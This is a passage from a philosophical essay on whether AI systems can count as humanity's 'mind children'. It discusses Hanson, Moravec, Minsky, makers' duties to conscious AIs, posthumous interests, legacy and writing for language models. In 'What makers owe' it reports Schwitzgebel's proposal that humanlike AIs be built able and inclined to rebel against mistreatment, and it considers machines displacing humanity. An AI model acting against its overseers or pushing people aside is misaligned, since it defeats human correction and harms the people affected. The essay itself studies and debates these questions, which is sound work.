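Haslanger replies to Velleman in *Family, Ancestry and Self*. According to Rulli, Haslanger points out that self-knowledge has many sources besides biological relatives. In *Our Sense of Self* (2019), Hilary Kornblith asks how accurate people's self-conceptions are when they draw them from family history. That question applies to Velleman's main example. His great-grandparents, Nathan and Golda, moved from Ukraine to London and then to New York, and he thinks the quality that drove them may be the one that makes him a malcontent, though he admits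 that this is "imaginative speculation".

The woman might learn more about herself from a violin pupil who shared her temperament than from some of her cousins. She would probably learn less from a language model. Because it was trained on so many writers, it might teach her something about how people write, but very little about herself.

Another approach starts from what parents and children have reason to do for each other. In *Which Relationships Justify Partiality?* (2010), Niko Kolodny asks why parents have reasons to favour their child that the neighbours lack. Part of his answer is shared history, which he illustrates with an example, retold by Brewer-Davis, of two travellers. One is helped along the road by many different strangers. He owes each of them gratitude, but once he has repaid it he moves on. The other receives all the same help from a single companion, and comes to owe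 that companion a more open-ended loyalty.

The adopted son has this kind of history with his mother, and the pupil has a smaller one with his teacher. The genetic daughter has none, and a novel can't have one with anybody. The language model is more like the traveller helped by strangers. Millions of people each contributed a tiny amount to it without meeting it, so even if it were a person, hardly any of them would have the kind of history with it that Kolodny describes. The woman who trains it might have more. But Brewer-Davis argues that shared history matters because two people gradually influence each other's minds, and people disagree about whether the model has a mind.

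Kolodny also recognizes reasons of solidarity between people who have a personal history in common, for example because both have worked on curing cancer. Machines that spent years on the same research as human scientists might qualify, but this would make them the scientists' colleagues rather than their children.

Kolodny also tries to explain why a genetic tie alone might give parents reasons to favour a child. On Rulli's account of his argument, my special concern for my own future rests partly on the continuous biological process that connects me to my future self. A child also comes from a biological process that began in a parent, under the direction of both parents' genes, so a similar concern for the child makes sense. Kolodny calls this argument doubly speculative, but it would explain why, when a hospital accidentally swaps two newborns, most people think the parents have gone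 home with the wrong babies, even if both couples would be equally good at raising either child.

Rulli accepts that the genetic tie may count for something here, but she thinks it would be reprehensible for parents with both genetic and adopted children to favour the genetic ones. She adds that a reason to favour an existing child is different from a reason to create a child.

### Machines as mind children

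Kolodny's biological process does not connect anyone to a machine, but Hans Moravec thought that culture, which he considered more important, does. In *Mind Children*, he observes that our genes usually survive us in our relatives, while "too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us". Culture, unlike genes, can pass from one generation of machines to the next without any human beings. He compares the machines of the 1980s to newborns that still need their parents' care, and expects them to grow up within a century.

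In a 1995 *Wired* article that Elon University has catalogued, he also predicted that robots are "much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are". Resurrection would go far beyond remembering us, but he would have to show that the robots would want to do it.

Moravec did not always treat these machines as one would treat children. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) predicts that robots will do the work while people enjoy a long retirement, and that only people will vote. Moravec expects few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers can build them to enjoy it. He cites creatures in nature that willingly serve others, including "self-sacrificing mothers". In that comparison, the robots are the parents and people are their children.

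In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Marvin Minsky (1994) calls robots our children but draws almost no line between them and us. He expects people to replace worn-out parts of their bodies, and eventually their brains, until they have made themselves into machines, so he sees little sense in talking about "us" and "them". He adds that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and that our job is to see that their work does not "end up in meaningless waste".

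This resembles some people's feeling that they owe it to their ancestors to continue the family. Minsky doesn't explain why machines would meet that obligation better than human grandchildren. He may be relying on his fear that human intelligence is near its limits, but a parent who learned that her grandchildren would be no cleverer than her would hardly think the family's efforts had been wasted. Some of his "children" would also be existing people with new parts. Their survival might satisfy their own wish to live longer, but not anyone's wish for a child.

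The wish for a child to bring up is easy to confuse with the wish not to die. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner where the host marvelled that his guests were in the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their consciousness instead. Uploading would replace children only for someone who wanted them as a way of not dying, since it wouldn't provide a child to bring up.

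### Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson, who once worked in AI research, offers an actual argument. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he writes that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants", and he defends the word in an essay called *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. Evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones, and to be wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones.
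2. A descendant is a later thing that inherits an earlier thing's features, including its tendency to cause more things like itself.
3. AIs are inheriting human culture, which now drives human evolution more than DNA does.
4. So AIs are our descendants, and we should indulge them.

The first premise is broadly true of animals and their young. Minsky mentions an octopus that stops eating after it spawns and starves to death, although it lives twice as long if someone removes a certain gland. But this indulgence evolved in animals whose young carried their DNA, and misleading cues can trigger it. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest. People don't usually feel parental towards everyone who picks up their accent or copies their recipes, although Hanson's definition counts them all as cultural descendants.

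That definition is very broad, as Hanson's own examples show. If you kick some pebbles and they knock others in the same direction, he accepts that the others are technically your descendants, though not valuable ones, because they share few features with you and friction soon stops them. A computer virus is also a descendant of its author, and Hanson thinks it could be a more valuable one if it could change its copies and so last longer. A novel is a descendant because it resembles its author and may lead other writers to write similar novels, though it depends on people to reproduce it.

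All five of the woman's candidates therefore count as descendants, including the egg-donor daughter she has never met. But so do the pebbles, which nobody has any reason to indulge, so being a descendant in this sense can't by itself be a reason for anything. Hanson says that the descendants who deserve more indulgence are those that inherit more from us, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants, and seem likely to spread widely in many circumstances.

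These criteria are more plausible, but they don't clearly favour machines that replace people. Such machines might spread very widely, and Hanson thinks they will inherit nearly everything in our culture that they can. But our other descendants include human children, and a machine society that replaced them would do badly on the third criterion. The ability to spread is also a strange reason to care about something, because it would favour a virus that mutates well over a daughter who decides not to have children.

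The third premise is already partly true, since language models learn from human writing. Hanson goes further in Quillette, writing that people are giving AIs tendencies to "express and value" things such as laughter, love, art and democracy, and that AIs will tend to pass these on when they build other AIs. But a system can learn to write about friendship without valuing it, and his claim about what AIs would pass on after people had gone is a forecast. Hanson earlier made similar claims about uploads, or "ems", which he also calls our descendants. In a 2016 Econlib review of his book *The Age of Em*, Bryan Caplan complained that Hanson simply assumes ems are just as human as we are. That assumption is easier to defend for a copy of someone's brain than for a machine built from scratch.

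The most serious problem is that Hanson never explains why we should care about having AI descendants, as one reader's reply to his essay points out. People care about human descendants because of instincts and traditions that don't extend to machines. Another reader argues that people rarely give descendants moral weight merely for being descendants. They love particular people they know, and feel attached to humanity because of what human beings share.

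Hanson answers that he is using "descendant" literally. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he argues, DNA is just one way of passing on features, and it was never going to last forever. That is a fair defence of his word choice. But parents' reasons come from things like having raised the child, having promised to look after her, or loving her, not from the theory of selection, so a new biological definition of "descendant" would not change any parent's obligations.

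His case is stronger if he only wants to weaken the fear of AI. He thinks this fear comes from an evolved suspicion of strange and powerful rivals, and argues that natural selection "does not approve" of turning that suspicion on one's own descendants. This should trouble someone whose only objection to machine successors is an instinctive dislike of strangers, but it doesn't address the objection of a father who wants his daughter to have a future.

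Hanson compares the fear of AI to a fear of letting people leave Earth in case settlers in space come to outnumber those at home. Before any settlers exist, he says, evolution gives no general reason to favour one kind of descendant over another. He adds that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. If machines were going to displace human beings, that exception would apply to everybody with human grandchildren, and so to almost everyone.

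### Being outlived

Calling machines our children appeals partly because good parents accept, and usually hope, that their children will outlive them and take over. Perhaps humanity could step aside for machines as gracefully as one generation can for the next.

Humanity would give up more by making way for machines than parents do by making way for their children. A mother who dies at eighty and leaves two grown sons loses nothing she could have kept by having no children, and her death makes room for people she loves. If humanity makes way for machines, it gives up the later human generations that parents usually make room for. Parents can accept their own deaths, but it is much less clear that they can accept, on behalf of others, that their grandchildren will have no place or that a stranger will have no children.

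How descendants treat their ancestors also matters. A commenter in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, grants that human generations differ in their values but points out that descendants don't typically have both the power and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. This is partly why parents can be relaxed about children who are unlike them. The replacement future is stipulated to be nonviolent, so this objection doesn't apply to it, but it still involves the loss of the grandchildren.

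Minsky was not resigned to being outlived himself. When he presented his ideas to several audiences, at least three quarters of the listeners seemed to feel that human lives were already too long, and it worried him that so many were resigned to dying. He thought there was a sounder argument that old people must die so that the young can weed out worn-out ideas, but he rejected that too, because he expected human minds to reach their limits anyway. If he was right to want more time, it is hard to see why humanity should not want it too.

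### What makers owe

If machines are our children in any sense, we may owe them something. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue for such duties without using Hanson's definition. Their premise is that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them. Some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any morally relevant way, so they would deserve similar consideration. Being made by us would not lower their standing, and would probably give us obligations to them that we don't ordinarily have to human strangers, similar to those "of parent to child or god to creature".

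These extra obligations come from responsibility. MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) quotes Eric Schwitzgebel's explanation that people who create genuinely conscious robots are substantially responsible for their welfare. Schwitzgebel also quotes the creature in *Frankenstein*, who offers to be mild and docile if his maker will "perform thy part". On this account, the duties fall mainly on whoever makes the machine. The woman in the example might have them towards her language model if it were conscious, but a novelist whose book was in its training data would have much weaker ones, if any.

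What we would owe machines depends on what they are like. Schwitzgebel (2019), in *Talk for Notre Dame, November 19*, warns that giving rights to machines that don't deserve them would sometimes sacrifice human lives for "empty shells", while refusing rights to machines that do deserve them would be the moral equivalent of slavery and murder. The comparison with parents may also overstate what we would owe simpler beings. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), writing about artificial life more broadly in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, say that its creators' obligations may resemble those of a parent to a child or of an owner to a pet.

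For AIs with humanlike standing, the duties are demanding. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza want such AIs to be free to explore values other than those we might impose. They particularly oppose designing AIs to want to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators, which is close to what Moravec expected of his contented robots. In the book manuscript *Humanlike* (2026), Schwitzgebel adds that designers should give these AIs the ability and the inclination to rebel if people mistreat them.

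None of this means we have a duty to give way to machines. Parents owe their children care and, later, independence. They may have to make large sacrifices, but they don't owe a grown son their house, and they must not sacrifice his sisters to improve his prospects. Even if machines were our children, human children would be too. A duty towards machines also couldn't be a reason to create them, because it would begin only once they existed. Rulli says the same of parents' reasons to favour a child.

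The duty to leave them free might still lead to the same result, if very capable machines used their freedom to push people aside. Parents of human children rarely face this danger, so ordinary ideas about parenthood give little guidance on how much control makers may keep. But Velleman's argument about donors suggests one answer. He thinks people should not deliberately create a child they know will lack something basic that children need. Someone who believes that such AIs would deserve freedom, and that we could not safely give it to them, has a similar reason not to make them.

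## Legacy: works, memory and the wish to outlast death

The woman who donated an egg, adopted a son and taught the violin also wrote a novel, which may outlive her. Many people who never want children want to leave something like it, such as a book, a bridge, a business or a good name. A legacy is what a person's actions leave behind after death. Someone who wants one may want to be remembered or to go on having effects. She may also want somebody to finish what she started or to understand what she made.

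A person can get one of these without the others. Herostratus burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus so that people would remember his name, and they do. Nobody knows who invented the stirrup, which changed travel and warfare across several continents. Most of Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, the Sagrada Família, was unbuilt when he died in 1926, and other architects spent the next century building it. Gregor Mendel published his paper on inheritance in peas in 1866, but biologists did not see its importance until 1900, sixteen years after his death.

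In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's remark that hair and nail clippings would not satisfy anyone who wants to leave a trace. Nozick thought people want others to know about the trace and know it is theirs, and want it to express something they consider important about themselves. Altshuler thinks expressing something important about themselves matters more to people than being known as the source of the trace. He points out that people care more about having descendants than about everyone knowing whose descendants they are.

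### Interests that outlast the person

A dead novelist never finds out whether anyone reads her books, so to say that it could still matter to her, one needs an account of how events after a death can be good or bad for the person who died. The best-known account is in Feinberg's 1977 essay *Harm and Self-Interest*. He says people have an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out, and that to harm them is to set back one of their interests. Some interests are in necessities such as health. Others come from long-range goals, such as writing a book or advancing a cause, in which people have a stake only because they want to achieve them. The want has to be stable, not a passing wish, and its object must be something they can reasonably hope for and help bring about.

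Feinberg then borrows a distinction from W. D. Ross. A want is fulfilled when the thing wanted comes about, and satisfied when the person feels content because they believe it has. Either can happen without the other. Feinberg thinks people mainly want fulfilment, because they feel content only if they believe they have got the thing itself. Fulfilment, unlike satisfaction, can come after death.

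The interests that survive a person's death concern such things as causes, the welfare of loved ones and the opinion others have of us. Other interests end at death, such as the wish to enjoy a dream house. Feinberg also observes that a person who wants to write an excellent book does not get what she wants when someone else writes one.

Feinberg supports this with three versions of a story in which a man spends thirty years building up an institution. In the first, it collapses a month before his death, but his friends hide the news and he dies content. In the second, it collapses soon after he dies. Feinberg thinks hardly anyone would deny that the collapse harmed the man in the first version, and he sees no relevant difference between the two, since the man never hears the news in either. In the third, people who had made him solemn promises destroy the institution after his death by spreading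 lies. They have betrayed someone, and it is hard to say who that could be other than the dead man.

Ernest Partridge replied in 1981 that an interest needs somebody to have it. As *The interests of the dead* reports, he thought Feinberg was committed to the absurd claim that "We owe X to P, and there is no P". Nothing that happens now can change any moment of a finished life. Partridge accepts Feinberg's comparison of the dead to living people who never discover that someone has libelled them, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He says that a libel that makes no difference to someone's life is still wrong but does not harm them.

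Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, recalls Thomas Nagel's example of a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back but are always polite to his face. Most people would call him unfortunate even if he never suspected anything. If they are right, something can be bad for a person without affecting their experience.

But the dead, unlike Nagel's man, do not exist, and Heathwood describes four answers to this problem. Some philosophers find a substitute for the missing person, some accept that harm can occur when there is no one to suffer it, and some deny that the harm happens at any particular time. The standard answer, which George Pitcher defended in 1984 and Feinberg later adopted, is that the victim is the living person, before death. In Pitcher's example, if the world blew up during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, this would make it true, during Reagan's own term,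 that he was the second-to-last president. The explosion would settle which descriptions of the past are true without causing anything to happen in the past. In the same way, the later collapse of the institution makes it true that its founder was spending thirty years on something that would fail.

Pitcher's answer seems the best of the four, since it identifies a victim without requiring the dead to exist. It also implies that if a novelist wanted readers in later centuries, an extinction long after her death could make her life less successful than it would otherwise have been.

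Many philosophers would still reject this. Heathwood notes that nothing can harm the dead if only pleasure and pain are good or bad for people, but that many things can if it is bad for people not to get what they want. But the wish for a legacy does not depend on whether the dead can be harmed. Partridge agrees that living people can care about what happens after they die, and that their survivors ought to respect this. He bases the duty on a kind of social contract, in which people keep promises to the dead partly because they want others to do the same for them.

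Partridge's reason for respecting the wills of the dead would be much weaker in a future that machines inherit, because machines that did not expect to die would have no wills of their own to protect. On Feinberg's view, breaking a promise to a dead person would still wrong that person, whether the survivors were humans or machines.

### Legacy as survival

Some writers make the bolder claim that people partly survive in what they leave behind. *The Significance of Future Generations* (Altshuler, 2020) quotes a 1961 editorial on nuclear war by the political thinker Hans Morgenthau, who wrote that as religious belief fades, people put their hope in the immortality of the world they leave behind. He thought a creative person belongs to an unbroken chain of people that is "made of the same stuff his mind is made of", and so will be immortal in his works. Nuclear war, he argued, would destroy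 the works along with everyone who might have valued them. Even heroism would lose its meaning, because no historian would be left to report it.

Altshuler gives this idea a philosophical basis, which he takes from Derek Parfit. Parfit thought that a person's survival consists in connections between earlier and later mental states, as when someone remembers an experience or carries out an intention. Death breaks these direct connections but leaves some indirect ones, because other people will remember the dead person, have thoughts that the dead person influenced, and act on their advice. Altshuler concludes that people survive in part through these connections, and that our concern for later generations is largely a concern for this kind of survival. On this account, leaving a trace such as an unread novel is not enough, because other people have to recognise the trace and have further experiences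 as a result.

Michael Slote, whom Altshuler quotes, objects that a book is not literally part of its author. Altshuler replies that even if partial survival is an illusion, the desire to leave traces shows that people care as if it were real. This claim about motives fits some legacies badly. People give money to hospitals anonymously, and parents hope that their daughters will think for themselves. A critic who spends his career attacking a book has thousands of experiences because of it, but few authors would take comfort in the thought of living on in him. Altshuler admits that people may have other reasons to care about those who come later.

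Mark Johnston, who compared Scheffler's argument to a Ponzi scheme, argues in *Surviving Death* (2010) that which future people count as you depends on whose interests you are disposed to treat as your own. For most people that means just one future person. But a truly good person gives everyone's legitimate interests the same weight as their own, and Johnston concludes that such a person literally lives on in the people who come later, while selfish people do not survive death. This kind of survival doesn't require a book, a monument or anyone remembering the dead person's name. But caring about people seems very different from being them. A mother who would die for her son does not expect to wake up as him, and her sacrifice would be less impressive if she did.

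In *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, Michael Cholbi (2015) doubts that the hope for later generations has to be about oneself. He considers people who have no sense of themselves as persisting through time and no interest in whether their values outlive them. They could still hope that humanity continues, simply because more good things would then happen. He calls the wish for later generations to complete one's own story "strangely egoistic", which is a fair complaint against somebody who wants posterity only as an audience. But the impersonal reason gives the novelist no reason to want people to read her book when there are better ones. It would also apply equally to machines whose existence was just as good as ours.

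### What psychologists have found

Much of the psychological research on legacy is about generativity, Erik Erikson's term for the concern to establish and guide the next generation. In *Childhood and Society* (1950), he made it the main task of middle age. Dan McAdams and Ed de St. Aubin (1992) devised a twenty-item questionnaire to measure it. One item asks people whether they feel that their contributions will exist after they die. In their sample, fathers scored higher than men without children, but women scored about the same whether or not they had children. Fatherhood may make men more generative, or generative men may be more likely to become fathers. The result for women suggests that people can have this concern just as strongly without having children.

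In an experiment with 312 American adults, Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber (2015) tried to strengthen the wish for a legacy by asking some participants to write a short essay about how they wanted future generations to remember them. All participants could then give part of a possible ten-dollar bonus to an environmental charity. Those who had written the essay gave more on average and reported stronger intentions to help the environment. It isn't clear whether the essay made them more generous by making them think about their reputation, future people or their own values. We also can't infer much about what people would do over a lifetime from a donation made minutes later.

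Terror management theory is a much more ambitious explanation. It grew out of *The Denial of Death* (1973), in which the anthropologist Ernest Becker argued that human culture is largely a defence against the knowledge that we will die. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had used the term "symbolic immortality" for the sense of outlasting death through things like children, works, groups or memory. In the 1980s, Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon used these ideas to predict that people who have just thought about death will hold on more tightly to whatever gives them a sense of outlasting it.

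In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others write about another topic, often an unpleasant one such as dental pain. The researchers then compare the two groups' attitudes. An early study, from 1989, tested 22 municipal court judges in Arizona. Judges who had written about their death set an average bail of $455 for a woman accused of prostitution, while the others set an average of $50. The researchers argued that the judges were defending the moral standards of their culture because belonging to it made them feel less mortal.

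Arnaud Wisman and Jamie Goldenberg (2005) applied the theory to the wish for children in four experiments that asked people how many they wanted. Men who had been thinking about death wanted more children than other men. Women who had been thinking about death wanted more than other women only when the researchers had told them that children are compatible with a career. If these results are right, people want children partly because they want to outlast death, as Diotima claimed.

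By 2010 the evidence looked strong. A review by Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35 between thinking about death and the predicted reaction, which is large for social psychology.

Larger studies have since failed to find the effect. In Many Labs 4, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated a well-known 1994 experiment in which thinking about death had made American students favour an essayist who praised the United States over one who criticised it. Seventeen laboratories took part, with 1,550 participants after exclusions. Some laboratories followed the original researchers' advice and others designed their own versions, but thinking about death had no detectable effect in either group. In Norway, Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad published their plans in advance, then ran two experiments with 101 and 784 people. They also found no effect,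 on either the traditional measures or new ones.

Defenders of the theory disputed the first of these results. Armand Chatard and colleagues pointed out that several laboratories had tested fewer people than the plan required, and reported that the effect reappeared when they excluded those laboratories and kept only the ones that had followed expert advice. Julia Haaf and colleagues then reanalysed the data under many exclusion rules, and most analyses favoured no effect.

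The older average of 0.35 does little to offset these failures, because experiments that work are more likely to be published. Nobody has shown that the findings about children are false, but they come from the same period and the same sort of writing task, and men and women reacted differently, which the theory had to explain. The findings are therefore weak evidence that anyone wants children because they fear death. People may well fear death and also want to leave something behind, but these experiments no longer give us much reason to think that the fear causes the wish, so they give little support to Altshuler's account of our motives.

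### Writing for machines

Some writers have begun to treat AI models as readers. In *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, a column from early 2025, Tyler Cowen, an economist with a widely read blog, recommends this to anyone who publishes. His reasons are mostly practical. Companies train language models on text from the internet, and many people now ask a model instead of searching, so a writer who influences the models also reaches their users. But he also thinks that writing for AIs is probably the best chance of "intellectual immortality". Nearly all thinkers are eventually forgotten, he writes, but "not by the AIs." His great-grandchildren could ask a model what he thought about something. He advises writers to publish on many subjects, and to show what upsets them and what they treasure, so that later models can imitate them better.

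According to *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, an article in The American Scholar, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern thinks that people who write now are influencing what future AI will be like, and that a superintelligence may one day recreate individuals from their writing, even if humanity has died out. The article compares this to Pascal's wager, since a writer who is wrong loses only some time. It adds that someone who dreads being brought back should make the opposite bet and never write anything.

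Gwern's *Writing for LLMs So They Listen* offers detailed, admittedly speculative advice. It recommends that writers record their values, unusual preferences and odd incidents from their lives, since language models can get well-documented facts elsewhere. Long quotations are risky because software that removes duplicate text from training data may delete the whole essay. A model that learns from the Harry Potter books also learns that their facts hold only inside the stories, so it doesn't recommend magical travel to people who are late for work. Gwern suspects that models discount whatever else a novel contains in much the same way.

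In November 2025 Scott Alexander criticised the practice of writing for AIs in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*. He is glad when a model refers people to his old posts, but expects that within a few years models will review the evidence as well as he does. He also doubts that arguments will change what models believe. If a model averages everything it has read, one essay on atheism would have little effect against thousands of years of writing about religion. A superintelligence that reasons for itself will soon be far beyond anything the essay could teach it. A good essay could make a difference only to an AI somewhere between the two, and Alexander can't see why an AI would work that way.

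He finds the idea of being recreated creepy. He dislikes AI imitations of his style, and he does not want to be an exhibit in a zoo of primitive bloggers. He also points out that many people share similar styles and opinions, so even a superintelligence might be unable to tell from his writing which of them to bring back.

Readers of Daily Nous' *Influential Ideas in an AI Era* were mostly hostile too. One borrowed Becker's phrase "immortality projects" and called the enthusiasm a proxy for religion. That may be true of some enthusiasts, but whether a machine could give an author what she wants is a separate question.

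### A dead author's books in a model

Suppose the novelist has died and a company has trained a language model on her book. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, to make the model better at predicting text, and her novel will have changed those numbers very slightly.

If she wanted people to remember her, the model can help while there are people to ask about her. Cowen mainly has this use in mind. Goedecke, a blogger who wants his writing to be in the training data, likewise hopes that models will share his ideas with human readers, and agrees with Alexander that trying to shape models' personalities is pointless. In the dependent future, where people live on, a model might keep her memory alive better than a library does. But Cowen is too confident that AIs will not forget. Companies replace their models and filter the text that they train new ones on, and a model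 may learn too little about a little-known novelist to say anything accurate about her. In the replacement future, there will be no great-grandchildren to ask about her. Her name might remain in the weights, but that would mean little unless some machine took an interest in her.

A machine can more easily carry on a writer's effects, since her book can affect the machine whether or not it understands the book. Craig Warmke, a philosopher quoted by Daily Nous, can't understand academics who would prefer a $100 cheque to influence over widely used models. But Andrew Richmond, commenting there, argues that famous writers influence models mainly because so many people have discussed them, and that an obscure writer can't match this just by adding her own text. Most authors affect only a few readers, so a small influence may be all she hoped for, but what she wanted it to do matters more. If she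 wrote to make people kinder to their parents, slightly changing a machine's predictions would not achieve that once there were no parents left.

Even where the influence would be large, she might have reasons not to want it. Alexander asks how far his "dead hand" should reach into the lives of his descendants. He hopes that future AIs will respect freedom and fairness, but thinks they would consult the dead only if they already had those values. He doesn't think he should impose his more personal tastes on anybody. People who can disagree with a book or stop reading it might not be free to reject a value built into the machines that run their society.

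If a novelist left her second novel half finished, a machine could complete it in her style. But if Feinberg is right about authorship, this would not fulfil her wish to write it herself. It might come closer to what she wanted if she had left notes and asked for someone to use them. Work done for its result is easier to hand over, as long as the result is still useful to someone. If a machine finished a dead scientist's search for a cancer cure after humanity had gone, the cure would be useless because there would be no patients.

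That leaves the wish for someone to understand her work. The American Scholar reports that the AI model Claude is already "disquietingly decent" at grasping its contributor's writing, though it sometimes needs a lot of prompting. The magazine suggests that machine readers may satisfy people who write to be analysed, but that writing to move readers may be at an end. It adds that some novelists may have to choose between writing for a machine and writing for no one, and that those who choose the machine may not be wrong.

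This division seems right. If a machine had been the first to see what Mendel's pea experiments showed, it would have understood him in the way that mattered to his science. Altshuler argues that an achievement is in an important sense incomplete without an audience, and that we want competent judges to honour our work for the right reasons. A machine might judge a proof more competently than any living mathematician. But a comic novelist wants readers to find the book funny, not merely to explain the jokes correctly.

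Altshuler's account of survival requires an author's traces to produce further experiences in somebody. He thinks other species would be a weak substitute for us after human extinction, because animals would have experiences but would not respond to anything individual in ours. A language model can respond in detail to the particular sentences the novelist wrote, but it may have no experiences, and if so, then on his account she does not live on in it at all.

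## Storytelling: the place of a life in a longer history

A novelist leaves books when she dies, but a woman who led a strike or hid a family from the secret police may leave no object behind, so what she did lasts only if people tell one another about it. In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt separates work, which produces durable things such as tables and temples, from action, by which she means starting something new among other people. Action leaves only stories behind, but she thinks they can reveal a person better than any product could. She believes we know who Socrates was far better than we know who Aristotle was, even though Socrates wrote nothing, because we have the story of Socrates's life but mainly just Aristotle's opinions.

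Arendt argues that nobody is the author of their own life story. People begin their stories and live through them, but other people's reactions affect how they turn out. The full meaning appears only at the end, "frequently when all the participants are dead", so historians understand an action better than those who took part in it. She makes a partial exception for Achilles, one of Diotima's heroes, who died so soon after his great deed that nothing he did later could spoil it, though he still needed a poet to tell his story.

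A storyteller in turn needs a community that remembers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt* explains. According to Arendt, the Greeks expected their city-states to be that community. Tsao (2002), in *Arendt Against Athens*, argues that she was describing their faith without sharing it. On his reading, she herself claims that we can make sense of an action only as part of a story about a particular person whom others recognize as having done it. This doesn't imply that anyone will keep telling the story.

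Arendt calls history "the great story without beginning and end", but human extinction would end it. If a story's meaning appears only to someone looking back after it is over, then no human could ever fully understand humanity's story, because none would be left when it ended. A machine might understand it in the replacement future, but nobody would in the empty future.

### Stories lived before anyone tells them

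In a chapter of *After Virtue* (1981), part of which is online as *Enacted Narratives, Intelligibility and Narrative Embedding* (2020), Alasdair MacIntyre describes us as at most co-authors of our lives, since we enter in the middle of a plot we did not choose and play minor parts in everyone else's. He also thinks that people live stories before anyone tells them. Louis Mink had denied this, arguing that life itself has no beginnings or endings and that hopes are unfulfilled only in stories we tell later. MacIntyre grants that we can call a hope unfulfilled only in retrospect, but replies that death is an ending in life itself. He adds that Andromache could mourn Hector before Homer told their story, and that countless couples like them never came to any poet's attention.

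MacIntyre's main reason is that an action makes no sense on its own. A man cutting a block of stone might be earning his wages, learning a trade or building a cathedral, and we can't tell which without knowing what came before and what he expects to follow. These histories are also part of larger ones, as Thomas Becket's career is part of the history of Henry II's reign. MacIntyre therefore thinks I can decide what to do only once I know which stories I am part of. He compares a whole life to a quest, whose unity comes from seeking what is good. Because he thinks every present contains some picture of a shared future, he could easily accept Scheffler's afterlife conjecture.

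MacIntyre and Arendt give different reasons for fearing a future with no one in it. If MacIntyre is right, the stonecutter's life had the shape of a story whether or not anyone ever tells it, and he would lose the rest of the larger story it belongs to. If Arendt is right, he would also lose anyone who could see what his part in that story had amounted to.

### Two lives with the same total

Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* that the order of events affects how good a life is. He imagines one life that begins in deprivation and ends in success and a peaceful retirement, and another that begins in bliss and ends in misery. To use made-up numbers, if well-being in successive stages were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the first life and 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the second, both would total 15, but most people would think the first life better. Dorsey (2015) calls this view the "shape of a life hypothesis"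 and notes that many philosophers treat it as decisive evidence that the value of a life is not the sum of its moments.

Velleman considers a proposal by Michael Slote to give later stages of a life more weight in the sum, but he thinks timing is not what matters. Suppose two politicians both have lives whose successive stages score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for well-being. One finally wins high office after years of struggle, while the other wins the lottery and retires. The victory makes the first politician's struggles worthwhile, whereas the lottery win makes the second's unnecessary. Since the scores and their order are the same, no formula that uses only those can explain why the first life seems better. Someone who thinks achievement is itself a benefit could score the election higher than the lottery win. But they would then be conceding much of Velleman's point, because the score for the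 last stage would depend on what had happened in the earlier ones.

He insists that later events can change the value of a life as a whole, but not how well off the person was at an earlier time. A miserable childhood stays miserable even if all the child's hopes come true at forty. The same distinction applies to events after death, which Pitcher thought could matter to the person who died. Susan B. Anthony campaigned for decades for women's right to vote in the United States and died in 1906, fourteen years before a constitutional amendment protected it. The amendment did nothing for her day-to-day happiness, but it arguably made her life that of someone who helped to win the vote.

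This does not imply that a history that improves is better than one that declines. Nobody lives through all of history, and a peasant in a terrible century gains nothing from a good one later unless something he did contributed to it. Lenman, who distrusts grand narratives of human existence, could accept this much, because it concerns particular people and what they were trying to do.

### People who do not see their lives as stories

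In *Against Narrativity* (2004), Galen Strawson rejects both the claim that people ordinarily experience their lives as stories and the separate claim that they must do so to live well. "Diachronic" people naturally think of their present self as something that existed in the distant past and will exist in the distant future. "Episodic" people do not, although they know they have been the same human being throughout. Strawson, who is Episodic, remembers falling out of a boat and the water rushing up towards him, but he has no sense that it happened to the self who is now remembering it. He takes no interest in what he has made of his life. He also counts Montaigne, Virginia Woolf and Bob Dylan as Episodic, and suspects that MacIntyre and his allies are describing only themselves.

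*Spectator to One's Own Life* objects that Strawson rests too much on his report of his own experience. It adds that a life without any sense of lasting through time would probably be psychologically fragmented and would certainly lack integrity. Lukić (2024) thinks Strawson has shown that narrative theories may not fit a very small number of people, but has not found an alternative to them. Stokes argues in *What's Missing in Episodic Self-Experience* that Strawson cannot show that nothing of moral importance depends on being Diachronic until he properly describes what being Diachronic is like.

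One honest report is enough to refute a claim about everybody, though. The charge about integrity also looks too strong, because a man can keep a promise knowing he made it, without feeling that the self who made it is still there. Strawson says his past shapes him much as past practice shapes a musician's playing, even when she doesn't remember the practice. He allows that people like him may be the minority.

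His objection concerns how people see their own lives, but someone can want a place in a longer history without caring about that. An Episodic physicist might have no interest in her biography and still badly want physics to continue. She would take little comfort in the idea that later discoveries would give her life a better shape. MacIntyre's point about actions still applies to her. Strawson dismisses as trivial the idea that making coffee is a narrative because the steps must be done in order. But a research programme or a cathedral, unlike a cup of coffee, may take so long that finishing it requires people who have not yet been born.

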